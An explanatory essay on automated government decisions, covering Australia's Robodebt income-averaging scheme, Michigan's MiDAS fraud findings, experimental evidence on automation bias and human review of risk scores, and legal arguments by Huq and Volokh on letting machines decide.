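The department had compared its records with tax data for years before Robodebt. The comparison turned up about 300,000 mismatches a year, and compliance officers investigated the 20,000 or so that looked most serious. An officer would read the file and ask the recipient for payslips. If that failed, the officer could use legal powers to demand payroll records from the employer. Departmental guidelines allowed averaging only after an officer had tried every possible way to find the real figures.

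Normally, whoever claims a debt has to show that it exists. Robodebt reversed this burden of proof. The department stopped demanding records from employers and treated the mismatch alone as enough to claim a debt, which recipients then had to disprove by showing what they had earned.

Many had little chance of doing so. The scheme reached back about five years, but the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed, and others were unhelpful. The letters went to addresses that might be years out of date. According to the Royal Commission's overview in Tasmanian Times, staff left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

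The department could have predicted the outcome from its 2015 trials, in which only about 40% of people made contact after the first letter and half of those accepted the tax office's figure. By 27 January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online system.

A mismatch may arise because the recipient hid income, worked irregularly, or had an employer who was careless about dates. A missing reply helps distinguish these causes only if people who owe money are more likely to ignore the letter than people who don't. Someone who has moved house won't answer whether they owe money or not. Yet the program treated a missing reply much as a court treats an admission, and until early 2017 it also automatically added the 10% penalty, which the law reserved for people who had refused or failed to provide information without a reasonable excuse.

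In his report, Glenn criticised the letters, the website and the difficulty of getting help, but he also concluded that the debts were accurate, "based on the information which is available" to the department when it decided. As in the heating grant example, he had found the argument valid, but ministers later cited his report as though he had found it sound. A paper from his office that July, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* (2017), came closer to the problem by explaining that the information going into the calculation had changed, although the calculation itself had not.

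In his report, Glenn also rejected the press's claim that the system had an error rate of about 20%. That was the share of people who received a letter and turned out to owe nothing once they had explained the mismatch, and Glenn pointed out that the old manual process had cleared a similar share. He was right that a query that ends in an explanation is not an error. But the 20% covers only people who answered, so it doesn't show how many of the others were paying debts they did not owe.

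### Why tribunal rulings did not stop the scheme

Recipients could take a debt to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reconsidered government decisions. Hundreds did, and most of the tribunal members who addressed averaging rejected it. *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024), a speech by the judge who was then the tribunal's president, gives the Royal Commission's count of first-level decisions between 2016 and 2022. In that count, 431 decisions questioned the legal basis for using averages to prove a debt, while about 114 accepted averaging in the circumstances of the case.

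The most important of these came early, in March 2017, when Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, held that averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment or create a debt in law. He had asked the department to answer specific legal questions and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend, and its written submissions did not address whether averaging was lawful. Afterwards it decided it had no grounds to appeal, and it did not mention the ruling to the tribunal in later cases.

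The program could continue because each first-level ruling changed only one person's debt. The department obtained other evidence, recalculated that debt, and kept using the formula for everyone else. The tribunal held first-level hearings in private and did not publish the decisions, so the next applicant would not have known that others had already won on the same point.

If the department had appealed, it would have risked that secrecy, since the tribunal usually published its second-level decisions. In May 2018 an internal recommendation advised against challenging one ruling because doing so would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". The department's lawyers found no error of law in the rulings, yet it went on averaging, arguing that not every tribunal member had rejected the method. It also did a poor job of informing senior officials about the rulings. Elizabeth Bundy, who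 ran the department's internal reviews, admitted to the Royal Commission that she had never read a 2017 ruling that the debts were unenforceable, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

The tribunal also saw few of the cases. Even if each of those 545 decisions concerned a different Robodebt victim, they covered about one victim in 800. To appeal, a person had to suspect that the calculation was wrong, and the debt notices did not explain how it was done.

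The scheme ended only after two recipients, Masterton and Amato, challenged their debts in the Federal Court. When Masterton brought her case in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as nil, hoping to end the case before the court could rule on averaging. Amato then brought another. After receiving the Solicitor-General's advice, the government announced that it would stop raising debts based on averaged tax data alone. Shortly afterwards, in November 2019, it settled Amato's case with a court declaration that such data could not establish a debt.

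A new tribunal replaced the old one in October 2024. It must publish decisions that contain significant conclusions of law, and its president can refer an important question to a senior panel, whose rulings other members must normally take into account. Kyrou thought these powers would have led the tribunal to act by March 2017, though he conceded that the department could still have avoided a panel ruling by offering to settle, as it later did with Masterton. The president's new duty to report systemic problems to ministers may matter more, because an agency cannot avoid it by settling a case.

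### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency automated a more serious decision when it used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to determine whether people who had claimed unemployment benefit had committed fraud. A person can owe money because of an innocent mistake, but a fraud finding means that they were dishonest.

MiDAS began deciding fraud cases automatically in October 2013. The agency also ran it on claims from the previous six years, as a state lawyer disclosed at a hearing reported in InsuranceNewsNet's *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system*. Records obtained by the Detroit Free Press, and described in Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, pointed to a major fault in importing data, which meant that MiDAS often accused people without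 all the information it needed to determine fraud.

This was partly a case of "garbage in", unlike the warehouse example, where the tax record was correct. But the rule was also at fault, because MiDAS made accusations when information was missing, and it should have sent those cases to an official. The state later acknowledged that no human had double-checked the conclusions, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* (2024). MiDAS also assessed large fines and penalties automatically.

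In Michigan, too, a fraud finding stood if the accused person did not contest it. The state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified the people MiDAS accused, so they could not appeal in time, as Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports. The agency then took money from people's pay and tax refunds.

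Reviewers later found that most of the automatic findings were wrong, but reports differ on the numbers. Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017) gives a 93% error rate for more than 50,000 potential fraud cases, which would mean at least 46,500 false accusations. InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* applies the 93% only to findings that no human had reviewed, and says the state had by then confirmed more than 20,000 false findings out of about 50,000. The second account is more likely, since 20,000 is 93% of about 21,500, a plausible number for the cases MiDAS decided alone. The total rose as the state checked more files, and the University of Michigan (2024) puts the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000.

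The auditor also found that fraud findings were upheld in only 8% of appeals. The appeal results are a poor estimate of the overall error rate, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. Those who managed to appeal usually won, but as in Australia, each win corrected only one person's record.

Two lawsuits dealt with the rest. The United Auto Workers union, a legal centre and several of the accused settled with the agency in early 2017, and one of those involved expected the deal to entitle more than 35,000 people to have their fraud findings reversed. Grant Bauserman and others had begun a separate class action in 2015, seeking damages because the state had taken their property without due process, meaning a fair chance to answer the accusation first. The agency argued that the state constitution gave them no right to sue for money.

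The Michigan Supreme Court did not settle that question until July 2022, when it allowed the claim in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). According to Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022), the vote was 4–3, and the court held for the first time that people could collect damages from the state for such a violation if state law offered no other remedy. Michigan agreed that October to pay US$20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after MiDAS stopped deciding cases alone.

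### Were officials to blame, or automation?

One can argue that software was incidental to all this and that officials who wanted savings broke the law. For Robodebt, the evidence for that view is strong. In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging and falsely stated that how income was assessed would not change. Beach called the scheme "a fiasco in public administration", and the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by misleading others about it. In its response to the Royal Commission, the Australian Government placed ultimate responsibility on ministers of the previous government,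 a conclusion that suited it politically but that the documents support.

Perhaps the best evidence for this reply is that people applied the same rule by hand. From July 2015, while programmers were still building the online system, staff worked through 100,000 mismatches using the approach it would later automate, including relying on tax data when nobody responded. The averaging also continued later, when the website worked so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary staff to handle enquiries. Involving an official therefore didn't protect people when the official was following the same instruction.

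But the reply doesn't explain why so many people received false debts. The department had known about the 300,000 annual mismatches for years, but had left most alone because investigating each one took an officer's time. Automation removed that limit, and the department planned about 783,000 interventions for 2016–17. At full speed the system sent 20,000 letters a week, roughly the number of files officers had previously reviewed in a year.

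The unlawful rule and the automation also depended on each other. To find out what a recipient had actually earned each fortnight, an officer had to contact them or an employer. Averaging produced a figure for every fortnight from an income total already on file, so the program could finish a case without anyone answering a question. The predicted savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. Officials chose the rule and are to blame for it, but much of its appeal must have been how cheaply a computer could apply it.

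The reply fits Michigan less well. An honest agency could have made the same mistake in importing data. The mistake would have done far less damage if someone had looked at the first few hundred accusations before the program sent out thousands more.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies publish the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts can examine them. It also recommended that the government consider empowering a body to monitor and audit such systems. Publishing the rule would have helped outsiders spot the averaging, but it would hardly have been enough. In December 2016 the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare organisations, told the minister in writing that averaging was producing false debts, but the government kept the scheme running for almost three more years.

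## Does a human reviewer catch the machine's mistakes?

Human reviewers sometimes catch the machine's mistakes, but less reliably than most rules about human review assume. An official who read Michigan's fraud accusations before they went out would have helped only by noticing their errors. In experiments, people who check a computer's output miss many of its errors and also reverse some of its correct results, so review reduces the number of wrong decisions only if reviewers correct more errors than they introduce.

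### Missing what the machine missed, and following it when it is wrong

Automation bias takes two forms. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system raised no alert. In a commission error, a person follows the system's wrong advice despite other evidence against it.

Suppose the city in the heating grant example gives its officials a program that flags doubtful wage records. If the program doesn't flag the payroll clerk's mistyped $2,800, and the official therefore never opens Ana Ruiz's pay slips, the official has made an omission error. An official who reads the pay slips showing $1,800 and still refuses the grant because the screen shows "refuse" has made a commission error.

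The distinction comes from research on aircraft cockpits, where designers had introduced computer aids to reduce human error. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave volunteers a simulated flying task, some with a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions, and some without. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. When it failed to announce an event, people who had it were more likely to miss the event than people who had only the instruments. They also followed some of its wrong recommendations when accurate instruments in front of them showed otherwise.

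*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews research which found that experts make these mistakes too, and that training reduces them but doesn't eliminate them. The reviewer's job is difficult partly because an organisation usually installs a system that does some task better than the staff, then asks the same staff to judge when it has gone wrong. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this one of the "ironies of automation" in 1983. Staff who no longer do the task themselves also get worse at it.

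### Risk scores in the laboratory

Much of the later research uses risk scores, which estimate how likely an arrested person is to miss court or be arrested again if released before trial. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, recruited 554 people through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read short profiles of 25 real defendants and estimated their risk, with a bonus for accuracy. Courts had released all the defendants, so the researchers knew whether each had missed court or been arrested again. One group of participants saw only the profiles, and the other also saw the score from a statistical model.

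A false positive here means predicting trouble from someone who caused none. The false positive rate was 17.7% for the unaided group and 14.8% for the group that saw the score. It would have been 10.1% using the score alone. The score helped people, but they lost much of the benefit by departing from it in the wrong cases.

On average, the score moved people's estimates about 61% of the way from the unaided group's predictions to the model's, so they were not following it blindly. But they couldn't tell when to trust it. Their ratings of the model's accuracy were unrelated to how well it had done on their 25 defendants, though 25 cases would be too few for anyone to judge it well. The more confident people were in their own predictions, the worse they did.

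The adjustments also differed by the defendant's race. When the model's risk estimate was higher than the unaided group's, people moved 68% of the way towards it for black defendants and 54% for white defendants. Human review can therefore add a bias that an audit of the software alone would miss.

The participants were laypeople paid about $3.50 for a short task, and their answers did not decide whether anyone went to jail. The study is good evidence that telling right advice from wrong is hard, but weaker evidence about how judges behave.

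### Officials, cadets and judges

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, who study public administration, ran a stricter test. They showed participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher, and told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants followed the algorithm no more than they followed the expert, so the researchers found no automation bias. A later experiment with civil servants had the same result. In one round, however, participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction was attributed to the algorithm or the expert.

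The result shows that officials deferred to a program no more than to a human expert, at least in that task. But an official who defers equally to a bad expert and a bad program will still let the program's mistake through.

Who the reviewer is seems to matter. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares members of the American public with cadets at the US Military Academy, both using an AI decision aid. The public followed incorrect advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. The experiment measured only these errors of commission, so it can't show whether the cadets would also have noticed something the aid failed to mention. Police officers in London did much worse in a field study that Green cites. When using live facial recognition, they judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

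The best evidence about judges comes from a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in Dane County, Wisconsin. The PSA calculates risk scores from a person's age and criminal history, and a fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The judge can either release the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or impose cash bail. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 cases in which chance determined whether the judge saw the recommendation. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

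| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge's decision differed from it | 30.1% | 24.5% |
| Judge imposed cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Judge imposed cash bail where the PSA recommended it | 43.3% | 51.6% |

Judges who saw the recommendation made decisions closer to it. Some decisions became stricter and others more lenient, so the overall use of cash bail hardly changed. The judges still departed from the recommendation in about a quarter of cases.

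Whether their decisions were any better is hard to measure, because nobody can observe what a person on cash bail would have done on a signature bond. Randomisation solves part of the problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each group contains the same unknown number of people who would miss court if released without a deposit. If 120 of the people released without a deposit miss court in the first group and 110 do in the second, the judges in the second group must have imposed bail on ten more of the people who would have missed court. Comparing the numbers of released people who did turn up gives the difference in unnecessary bail in the same way.

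By that method, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in accuracy for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. The judges also didn't get noticeably better at choosing which recommendations to reject. The analysis, which used interim data, appeared in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2025. An earlier analysis by Kosuke Imai and colleagues, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect, but it found hints that the PSA made judges more lenient towards women and stricter with men it rated as risky.

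### When people ignore good advice

The Dane County judges did not simply approve the tool's recommendations, and judges in other courts seem to have behaved similarly. In 2011, Kentucky began requiring risk assessments for all pretrial decisions. The tool recommended immediate release without payment for 90% of defendants, but according to Green and Chen, the release rate rose only slightly, to 35%, and then gradually fell back. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review the research on judges and conclude that it does not suggest over-reliance. They cite work by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac on a Virginia sentencing tool that influenced judges less over time.

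Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is the tendency to discount a program's forecasts after seeing it make a mistake, even if it still does better than the human alternative. Researchers have also found algorithm appreciation, in which laypeople give more weight to advice from an algorithm than to the same advice from a person. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), which reports a field experiment in college admissions, discusses both findings and describes the relationship between advice and decision as highly dependent on context.

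The two findings are compatible because people can trust a system too much before they have seen it fail and too little afterwards, and either way they are not sorting its good answers from its bad ones. The same 2026 paper cites Sele and Chugunova, who found that human monitors were *less* likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations. A high override rate is therefore evidence that reviewers are making choices, but it doesn't show whether those choices are good.

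Some of the 62 judges in a 2025 study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, described by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, outperformed the algorithm when they overrode it. Those judges were less likely to release people whose cases had aggravating circumstances or involved violence against an adult. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicted little. The sample is small, but the results suggest that good overrides depended on picking the relevant facts out of the file.

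Researchers analysed four years of decisions by child welfare workers who used an algorithm to help screen calls about children. They found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the rates at which the agency took up reports about black and white children. The workers reduced the gap to 9%, partly by adjusting for limitations they knew the algorithm had.

The judges' results may not hold in a benefits office, where an official with 150 files a day doesn't hear from both sides, decide in public or have a judge's professional habit of independence. None of the experiments above put anyone in that position, which is a serious gap because Robodebt and MiDAS were both benefits systems.

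### Can a rule requiring human review do harm?

Green collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made by software alone, some require that officials keep their discretion, and others require "meaningful" human involvement. Almost all assume that people can oversee the algorithms effectively.

He argues that when a government wants to use an algorithm that critics consider inaccurate or unfair, it answers them by promising that a person will make the final decision. But people cannot reliably spot the algorithm's mistakes, so the promise removes the political objection without fixing the algorithm. The agency can then praise the system's precision when it wants to expand it and call it only a second opinion when someone complains. He also argues that requiring human review tends to shift blame from the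 managers who bought the system to the official who clicked "accept".

Green's main example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a commercial risk score, when sentencing. The court was worried about errors and bias, so it required written warnings with the score and said that the score could inform a sentence but not determine it. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green calls this a contradiction, because the score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences.

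That part of the argument seems hasty. A score could change the outcome in a few borderline cases and make no difference in Loomis's. The court's position becomes meaningless only if judges say in every case that the score changed nothing. Admittedly, they could easily say so, and it would be hard to check.

The Dane County trial is better evidence against Green's claim that people typically override algorithms for the worse. He relied partly on evidence that American judges detained people whom the tools would have released. In Dane County the PSA was harsher than the judges, and about 70% of their departures from it were towards leniency. If the PSA had decided alone, without judges to overrule it, more people would have faced unnecessary bail.

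But the judges who never saw the recommendation did just as well, so the trial gives little reason to buy the tool, and in that respect it supports Green. He wants agencies to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision at all, to produce evidence that the proposed kind of oversight works, and to win public approval before using the algorithm. He does not want to remove the human and let the software run alone.

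A version of Green's objection also applies to his alternative, because a written justification can give false comfort too, as Robodebt's misleading Cabinet proposal did. The report he proposes would at least be public, and would come before the agency sent its first letter. Its usefulness depends largely on whether anyone outside the agency has the skill and time to read it.

### Checking every file

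Review can fail even when the reviewer is diligent. Suppose a program makes 10,000 decisions and gets 400 wrong. An official reads every file, catches 30% of the wrong decisions and mistakenly overturns 2% of the right ones. This corrects 120 errors but adds 192, so the total rises from 400 to 472. The numbers are invented, but a 2% error rate would be respectable in most offices.

The official corrects 120 of the 400 wrong decisions and leaves 280. The official also changes 2% of the 9,600 right decisions to wrong ones, which adds 192 errors. After the review, 280 + 192 = 472 decisions are wrong, 72 more than before.

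To state the condition generally, let *e* be the share of decisions that are wrong at the start, *c* the share of wrong ones that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of right ones that the reviewer overturns. Then:

share wrong after review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Review reduces the number of errors only if it corrects more than it creates:

e × c > (1 − e) × f, which is the same as c / f > (1 − e) / e

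With 4% of decisions wrong, the right-hand side is 0.96 / 0.04 = 24. The official's ratio is 30 / 2 = 15, which is too low. The official would have to catch 48% of the errors, or cut the slip rate to 1.25%, to break even. The same official would do more good than harm if the program got more than 6.25% of cases wrong. This is an example of Bainbridge's irony, since a reviewer has to become more discriminating as the software improves just to avoid doing harm.

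From outside, this review would look healthy. The official overturns 312 decisions, or 3.1%, which is close to the program's true error rate of 4%. The official would also satisfy some guidance that treats regular disagreement with the software as a sign of meaningful oversight. Yet 192 of the 312 overturned decisions had been right.

Counting errors equally may be wrong. If each of the program's mistakes denies heating money to a poor family, and each of the official's mistakes pays $400 to someone slightly over the limit, a city could reasonably prefer the 472 errors. It would do so if it considered a wrongful refusal more than 1.6 times as bad as a wrongful payment (192 / 120). But somebody has to decide on that weighting openly, and the argument fails if some of the official's mistakes take grants away from people who qualified.

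### Reviewing only appeals

Suppose instead that the official, no more skilled than before, reviews only appealed cases. A quarter of the 400 wronged people appeal, along with 1% of the other 9,600, making 100 justified appeals and 96 unjustified ones.

| | Every file | Appeals only |
|---|---|---|
| Files read | 10,000 | 196 |
| Wrong decisions corrected | 120 | 30 |
| Right decisions overturned | 192 | About 2 |
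| Decisions still wrong | 472 | About 372 |

Reading 2% of the files gives a better result than reading all of them because the applicants have already sorted them, using information the program lacks, such as what they earned last month. About half the files the official reads now contain an error, instead of one in 25, so a ratio of 15 is ample.

Even a perfect appeals officer would miss the 300 wronged people who never appealed. An officer who caught 90% of the errors in the appeals would leave 312 wrong decisions, while the same officer reading every file, with the same 2% slip rate, would leave 232. Appeals work better when reviewers are mediocre, and full review works better when they are very good, if the agency can afford it.

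An appeal rate of 25% is also optimistic. Green observes that a right to request human review puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed, and that many of them lack the means or knowledge to use that right. At the Robodebt rate of about one tribunal decision for every 800 victims, 400 wronged people would bring an average of 0.5 appeals.

### What makes review work

Experiments support only some of the features below, and the case for the others rests on arithmetic or on what went wrong in Australia and Michigan.

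A reviewer probably needs independent access to the facts most. If the official reviewing Ruiz's refusal sees only the wage record of $2,800, they can't discover that she earned $1,800, however careful they are. The official needs her pay slips, or a phone call to her employer. To catch the misreading about child support, the official needs the ordinance and permission to read it differently from the program. Without that permission, the official is no more use than the Robodebt staff who averaged incomes by hand. The judges who beat the algorithm in the study by Angelova and her colleagues seem to have done so by using facts in the case reports that the algorithm left out.

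According to the studies that Green reviews, explaining the software's reasoning can make people trust a recommendation more even when it is wrong, and showing people how a model works can make them worse at noticing its errors. Having reviewers commit to a preliminary answer before they see the machine's seems more promising. Green cites two experiments in which this helped, one of them from *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019). The method takes more work, since the reviewer has to do the whole task, and a manager under pressure will be tempted to drop it. Even then, *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2020) raises the concern that risk scores make officials concentrate on reducing risk at the expense of other values, such as a defendant's liberty.

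Time matters too, although there is less direct evidence than one would expect. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite research showing that workload affects how people respond to automated advice, but nobody has established how many minutes a benefits file needs. In the earlier example, reviewing 10,000 files at three minutes each takes 500 hours. Spending those hours on the 196 appeals instead would allow about two and a half hours for each, enough to telephone an employer and read the ordinance.

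Reviewers also need authority to overturn the result. Green points out that formal authority doesn't achieve much alone, because judges and most officials in high-stakes cases already have it. Even a little extra work can discourage reviewers from using it. The child welfare agency in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has required staff to give written reasons and get a supervisor's approval for overrides. That may prevent careless overrides, but it also makes agreeing with the software the easy option. Green wants researchers to test such requirements. They could also test requiring reasons for a random selection of acceptances as well as for overrides.

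Auditing a random sample of decisions lets an agency estimate how many errors remain, which none of the above can do. Appeals, in particular, can't provide that number. In the example, half of the appeals are justified although only 4% of all decisions are wrong, and the agency grants just 32 appeals. If auditors draw 500 of the 10,000 original decisions at random and investigate each one thoroughly, they should find about 20 errors, and their estimate of the error rate will usually be within two percentage points of the truth. The sample includes people who never complained. But the auditors must check pay slips and contact employers, because they will repeat the reviewer's mistakes if they only reread the file.

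*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes building American administrative law around such checks. Federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact". Under the proposal, an agency would keep a file on each system's purpose, testing, monitoring and versions, and courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems against set standards. One audit could then support thousands of decisions. The proposal is untested, and deference is risky because a judge who can't tell a thorough audit from a perfunctory one will defer to both.

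Finally, someone must have the power to stop the system when appeals reveal a pattern. In a rule-executing program, the 400 errors may all come from one faulty loop rather than being unrelated, as assumed so far. The 30 successful appeals would then have the same cause, and an official who noticed could halt the refusal letters, search the files for that cause and correct the other 370 decisions, including those of the 300 people who never appealed. Australia's tribunal members spotted the flaw in averaging but had no power to stop the system. An agency could set a trigger in advance so that stopping it doesn't depend on anyone's courage. For example, after ten successful appeals on the same ground, the program would send no more refusals until someone outside the team that runs it had found the cause.

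## What is the case for letting a machine have the last word?

Human reviewers often fail to correct a program's mistakes. Some legal scholars therefore argue that where a machine decides better than people do, the law should stop relying on people as the safeguard.

This argument often combines three claims that need different evidence: that the program is more accurate than officials, that it should decide first, and that its decisions should be final. If the city's program makes fewer mistakes about heating grants than its officials do, the city has a good reason to let it decide first, because most applicants will get the right answer sooner. But greater accuracy doesn't show that the program's decisions should be final, leaving Ana Ruiz with nobody to turn to if her letter is wrong. The program could be more accurate than every official and still be wrong about Ruiz, and someone holding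 her pay slips might easily see the mistake. To justify making the program's decisions final, the city would have to show that reopening them does more harm than good.

### Huq's case against a right to a human decision

In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using a machine-learning model that was very good at finding defective water pipes. The people who took over found far fewer. Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, uses the episode in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) to show that insisting on human judgement has drawbacks. European data protection law gives people a qualified right to avoid purely automated decisions. Huq looked for an argument that would justify a general right of this kind against the state and found none.

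Huq begins by pointing out that people are involved in every machine decision, because engineers choose the data, the design and the goal. A right to a human decision must therefore be a right to have someone exercise judgement *after* the machine has classified a particular person. Huq then looks for a reason why this timing should matter.

One argument is that accuracy gives no reason to require a human decision. American constitutional law guarantees a process that keeps the risk of error acceptably low across many cases, not a correct result for any one person. If a machine makes fewer errors than a human, this standard favours the machine.

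The wish to take part in a decision does not justify requiring a human to make it. Most defendants speak through lawyers, and criminal procedure may confuse them about as much as an algorithm would. Huq adds that a welfare claimant may find it humiliating to have a hurried stranger judge their life, and might prefer an impersonal program. That is plausible for an overloaded benefits office, though he presents it as a possibility, not a finding.

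Another objection is that machines judge people by statistics about others like them. Huq borrows an example from the philosopher Martin Smith, in which a laptop's screen is blue nine-tenths of the time. The owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue because it usually is. A friend who walks past believes it because she sees it. If the screen had been red, only the friend's belief would have been different. Huq accepts that this difference matters when the state blames someone for a past act, because punishment based on group statistics falls on people however they behave and so cannot deter them. He thinks it matters much less for predictions and notes that a machine can also use evidence about the individual.

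Huq argues that the state should not use a machine where it lacks enough past data, where there is no measurable outcome to predict, or where the decision has a moral component. These limits exclude much of what happens in civil and criminal trials. His argument covers welfare decisions and bail predictions, but it does not support letting a machine decide guilt.

Within those limits, Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which courts could enforce. In statistics, a forecast is well calibrated if, for example, about 10% of the people given a 10% risk of missing court go on to miss it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that very few studies of criminal risk tools report calibration. Huq uses the term more broadly, to mean that the tool should have sound training data, meet common industry standards, and respect due process, privacy and equality. He admits that much of this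 still needs defining. Meeting industry standards also means little if the industry's products are poor. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* restates the proposal as a right to better decisions, whether a person or a machine makes them.

Even a calibrated tool can treat groups unequally. In this invented example, people in both groups have a 60% chance of missing court if they are labelled "high risk" and a 10% chance if they are labelled "low risk".

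| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Labelled high risk | 50 | 20 |
| High-risk people who would miss court | 30 | 12 |
| Labelled low risk | 50 | 80 |
| Low-risk people who would miss court | 5 | 8 |
| People who would attend | 65 | 80 |
| Of these, labelled high risk | 20 (31%) | 8 (10%) |

The labels mean the same thing for everyone, yet someone in group A who would have turned up is three times as likely to be labelled wrongly. When groups differ in how often they miss court, no imperfect tool can equalise every such measure at once. Huq replies that returning to human judges wouldn't solve this, because they would produce the same inequality with more errors. The strength of his reply depends on the evidence that judges do make more errors.

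### Volokh's test for an AI judge

In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), Eugene Volokh, then a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, made a bolder case than Huq. He argued that if a program's opinions are good enough, society should in principle accept it as a judge, regardless of how it produces them.

He proposes a contest named after John Henry, the railway worker of American folklore who raced a steam drill. The program competes against, say, ten average human judges on ten cases. A panel of experts grades the opinions without knowing who or what wrote each one, and the program passes if it does at least as well as the average human. It doesn't have to match the best judges, because courts can't fill every post with them.

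The panel judges an opinion by whether it persuades them that its result is correct. Volokh's program would write the most persuasive opinion it could for each possible result, estimate how likely each opinion was to persuade, and choose the result whose opinion scored highest. Once judges found they almost never needed to change its drafts, they could promote it from assistant to judge, much as a law firm stops checking an associate's work after making them a partner.

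In a similar test on an easier task, sixteen law professors wrote 40 questions of the kind that contracts students ask, answered them, and then compared anonymous answers. They preferred a language model's answer to another professor's about 75% of the time.

The obvious objection is that a persuasive opinion can be wrong. Volokh replies that a panel of retired judges would be hard to fool, and that experts who are persuaded think, by definition, that the answer is right. This reply works better for questions of law than for questions of fact. If the file wrongly gives Ruiz's wages as $2,800, a flawlessly reasoned opinion refusing her grant will persuade everyone who reads the same file. Volokh therefore wants a separate test for fact-finding, using recorded testimony from cases where the organisers know the truth from evidence they have held back. To catch errors like the one in Ruiz's file,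 they would also have to include cases with false records.

Ten cases are also too few. Imagine a program that gets 96% of 10,000 grants right, but 300 of its 400 errors fall on the 500 applicants with irregular hours. Its error rate is 60% for that group and about 1% for everyone else. The chance that ten randomly chosen cases include nobody from that group is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the program would probably pass without anyone noticing its worst fault. A fair contest would need to test each such group separately, and the organisers would have to identify the groups beforehand.

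In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi rejects the whole approach, arguing that even a program that perfectly predicted a good judge's decisions would rely on correlations, such as patterns of syntax in legal texts, which aren't the kind of grounds a valid judgment needs. Volokh answers that human judges often can't say why they believed a witness either, and that they write their justifications afterwards.

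He is probably right about the judges, but stated reasons also have a practical use. A litigant who refutes a judge's reasons on appeal expects the next case to go differently. If the program's reasons have nothing to do with how it reached the result, refuting them may not change how it decides the next case.

Volokh worries most about hackers and about lawyers who discover a phrase that tricks the program. He would require a constitutional amendment before American courts used AI judges, and would try them first in arbitration, where businesses could agree to use them.

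### Do machines predict better than judges?

Bail was the leading example when Huq wrote that machines often make fewer errors than people. In a 2018 study of New York City, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model on past cases to predict which defendants would miss court. In simulations, using the model could reduce missed court dates by about a quarter without jailing more people, or reduce the number of people jailed by about 42% without more missed dates. It could also reduce racial disparities.

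As in the Dane County trial, nobody could observe what the detained defendants would have done if released. Kleinberg and colleagues got round part of the problem by comparing strict and lenient judges. Suppose that chance sends 100 similar defendants to each of two judges:

1. The lenient judge releases 90, and 18 of them miss court.
2. The strict judge releases 80, and 15 of them miss court.
3. The model ranks the lenient judge's 90 by risk and "jails" the top ten, six of whom did in fact miss court.
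4. That leaves 80 people released and 12 missed dates, against the strict judge's 15.

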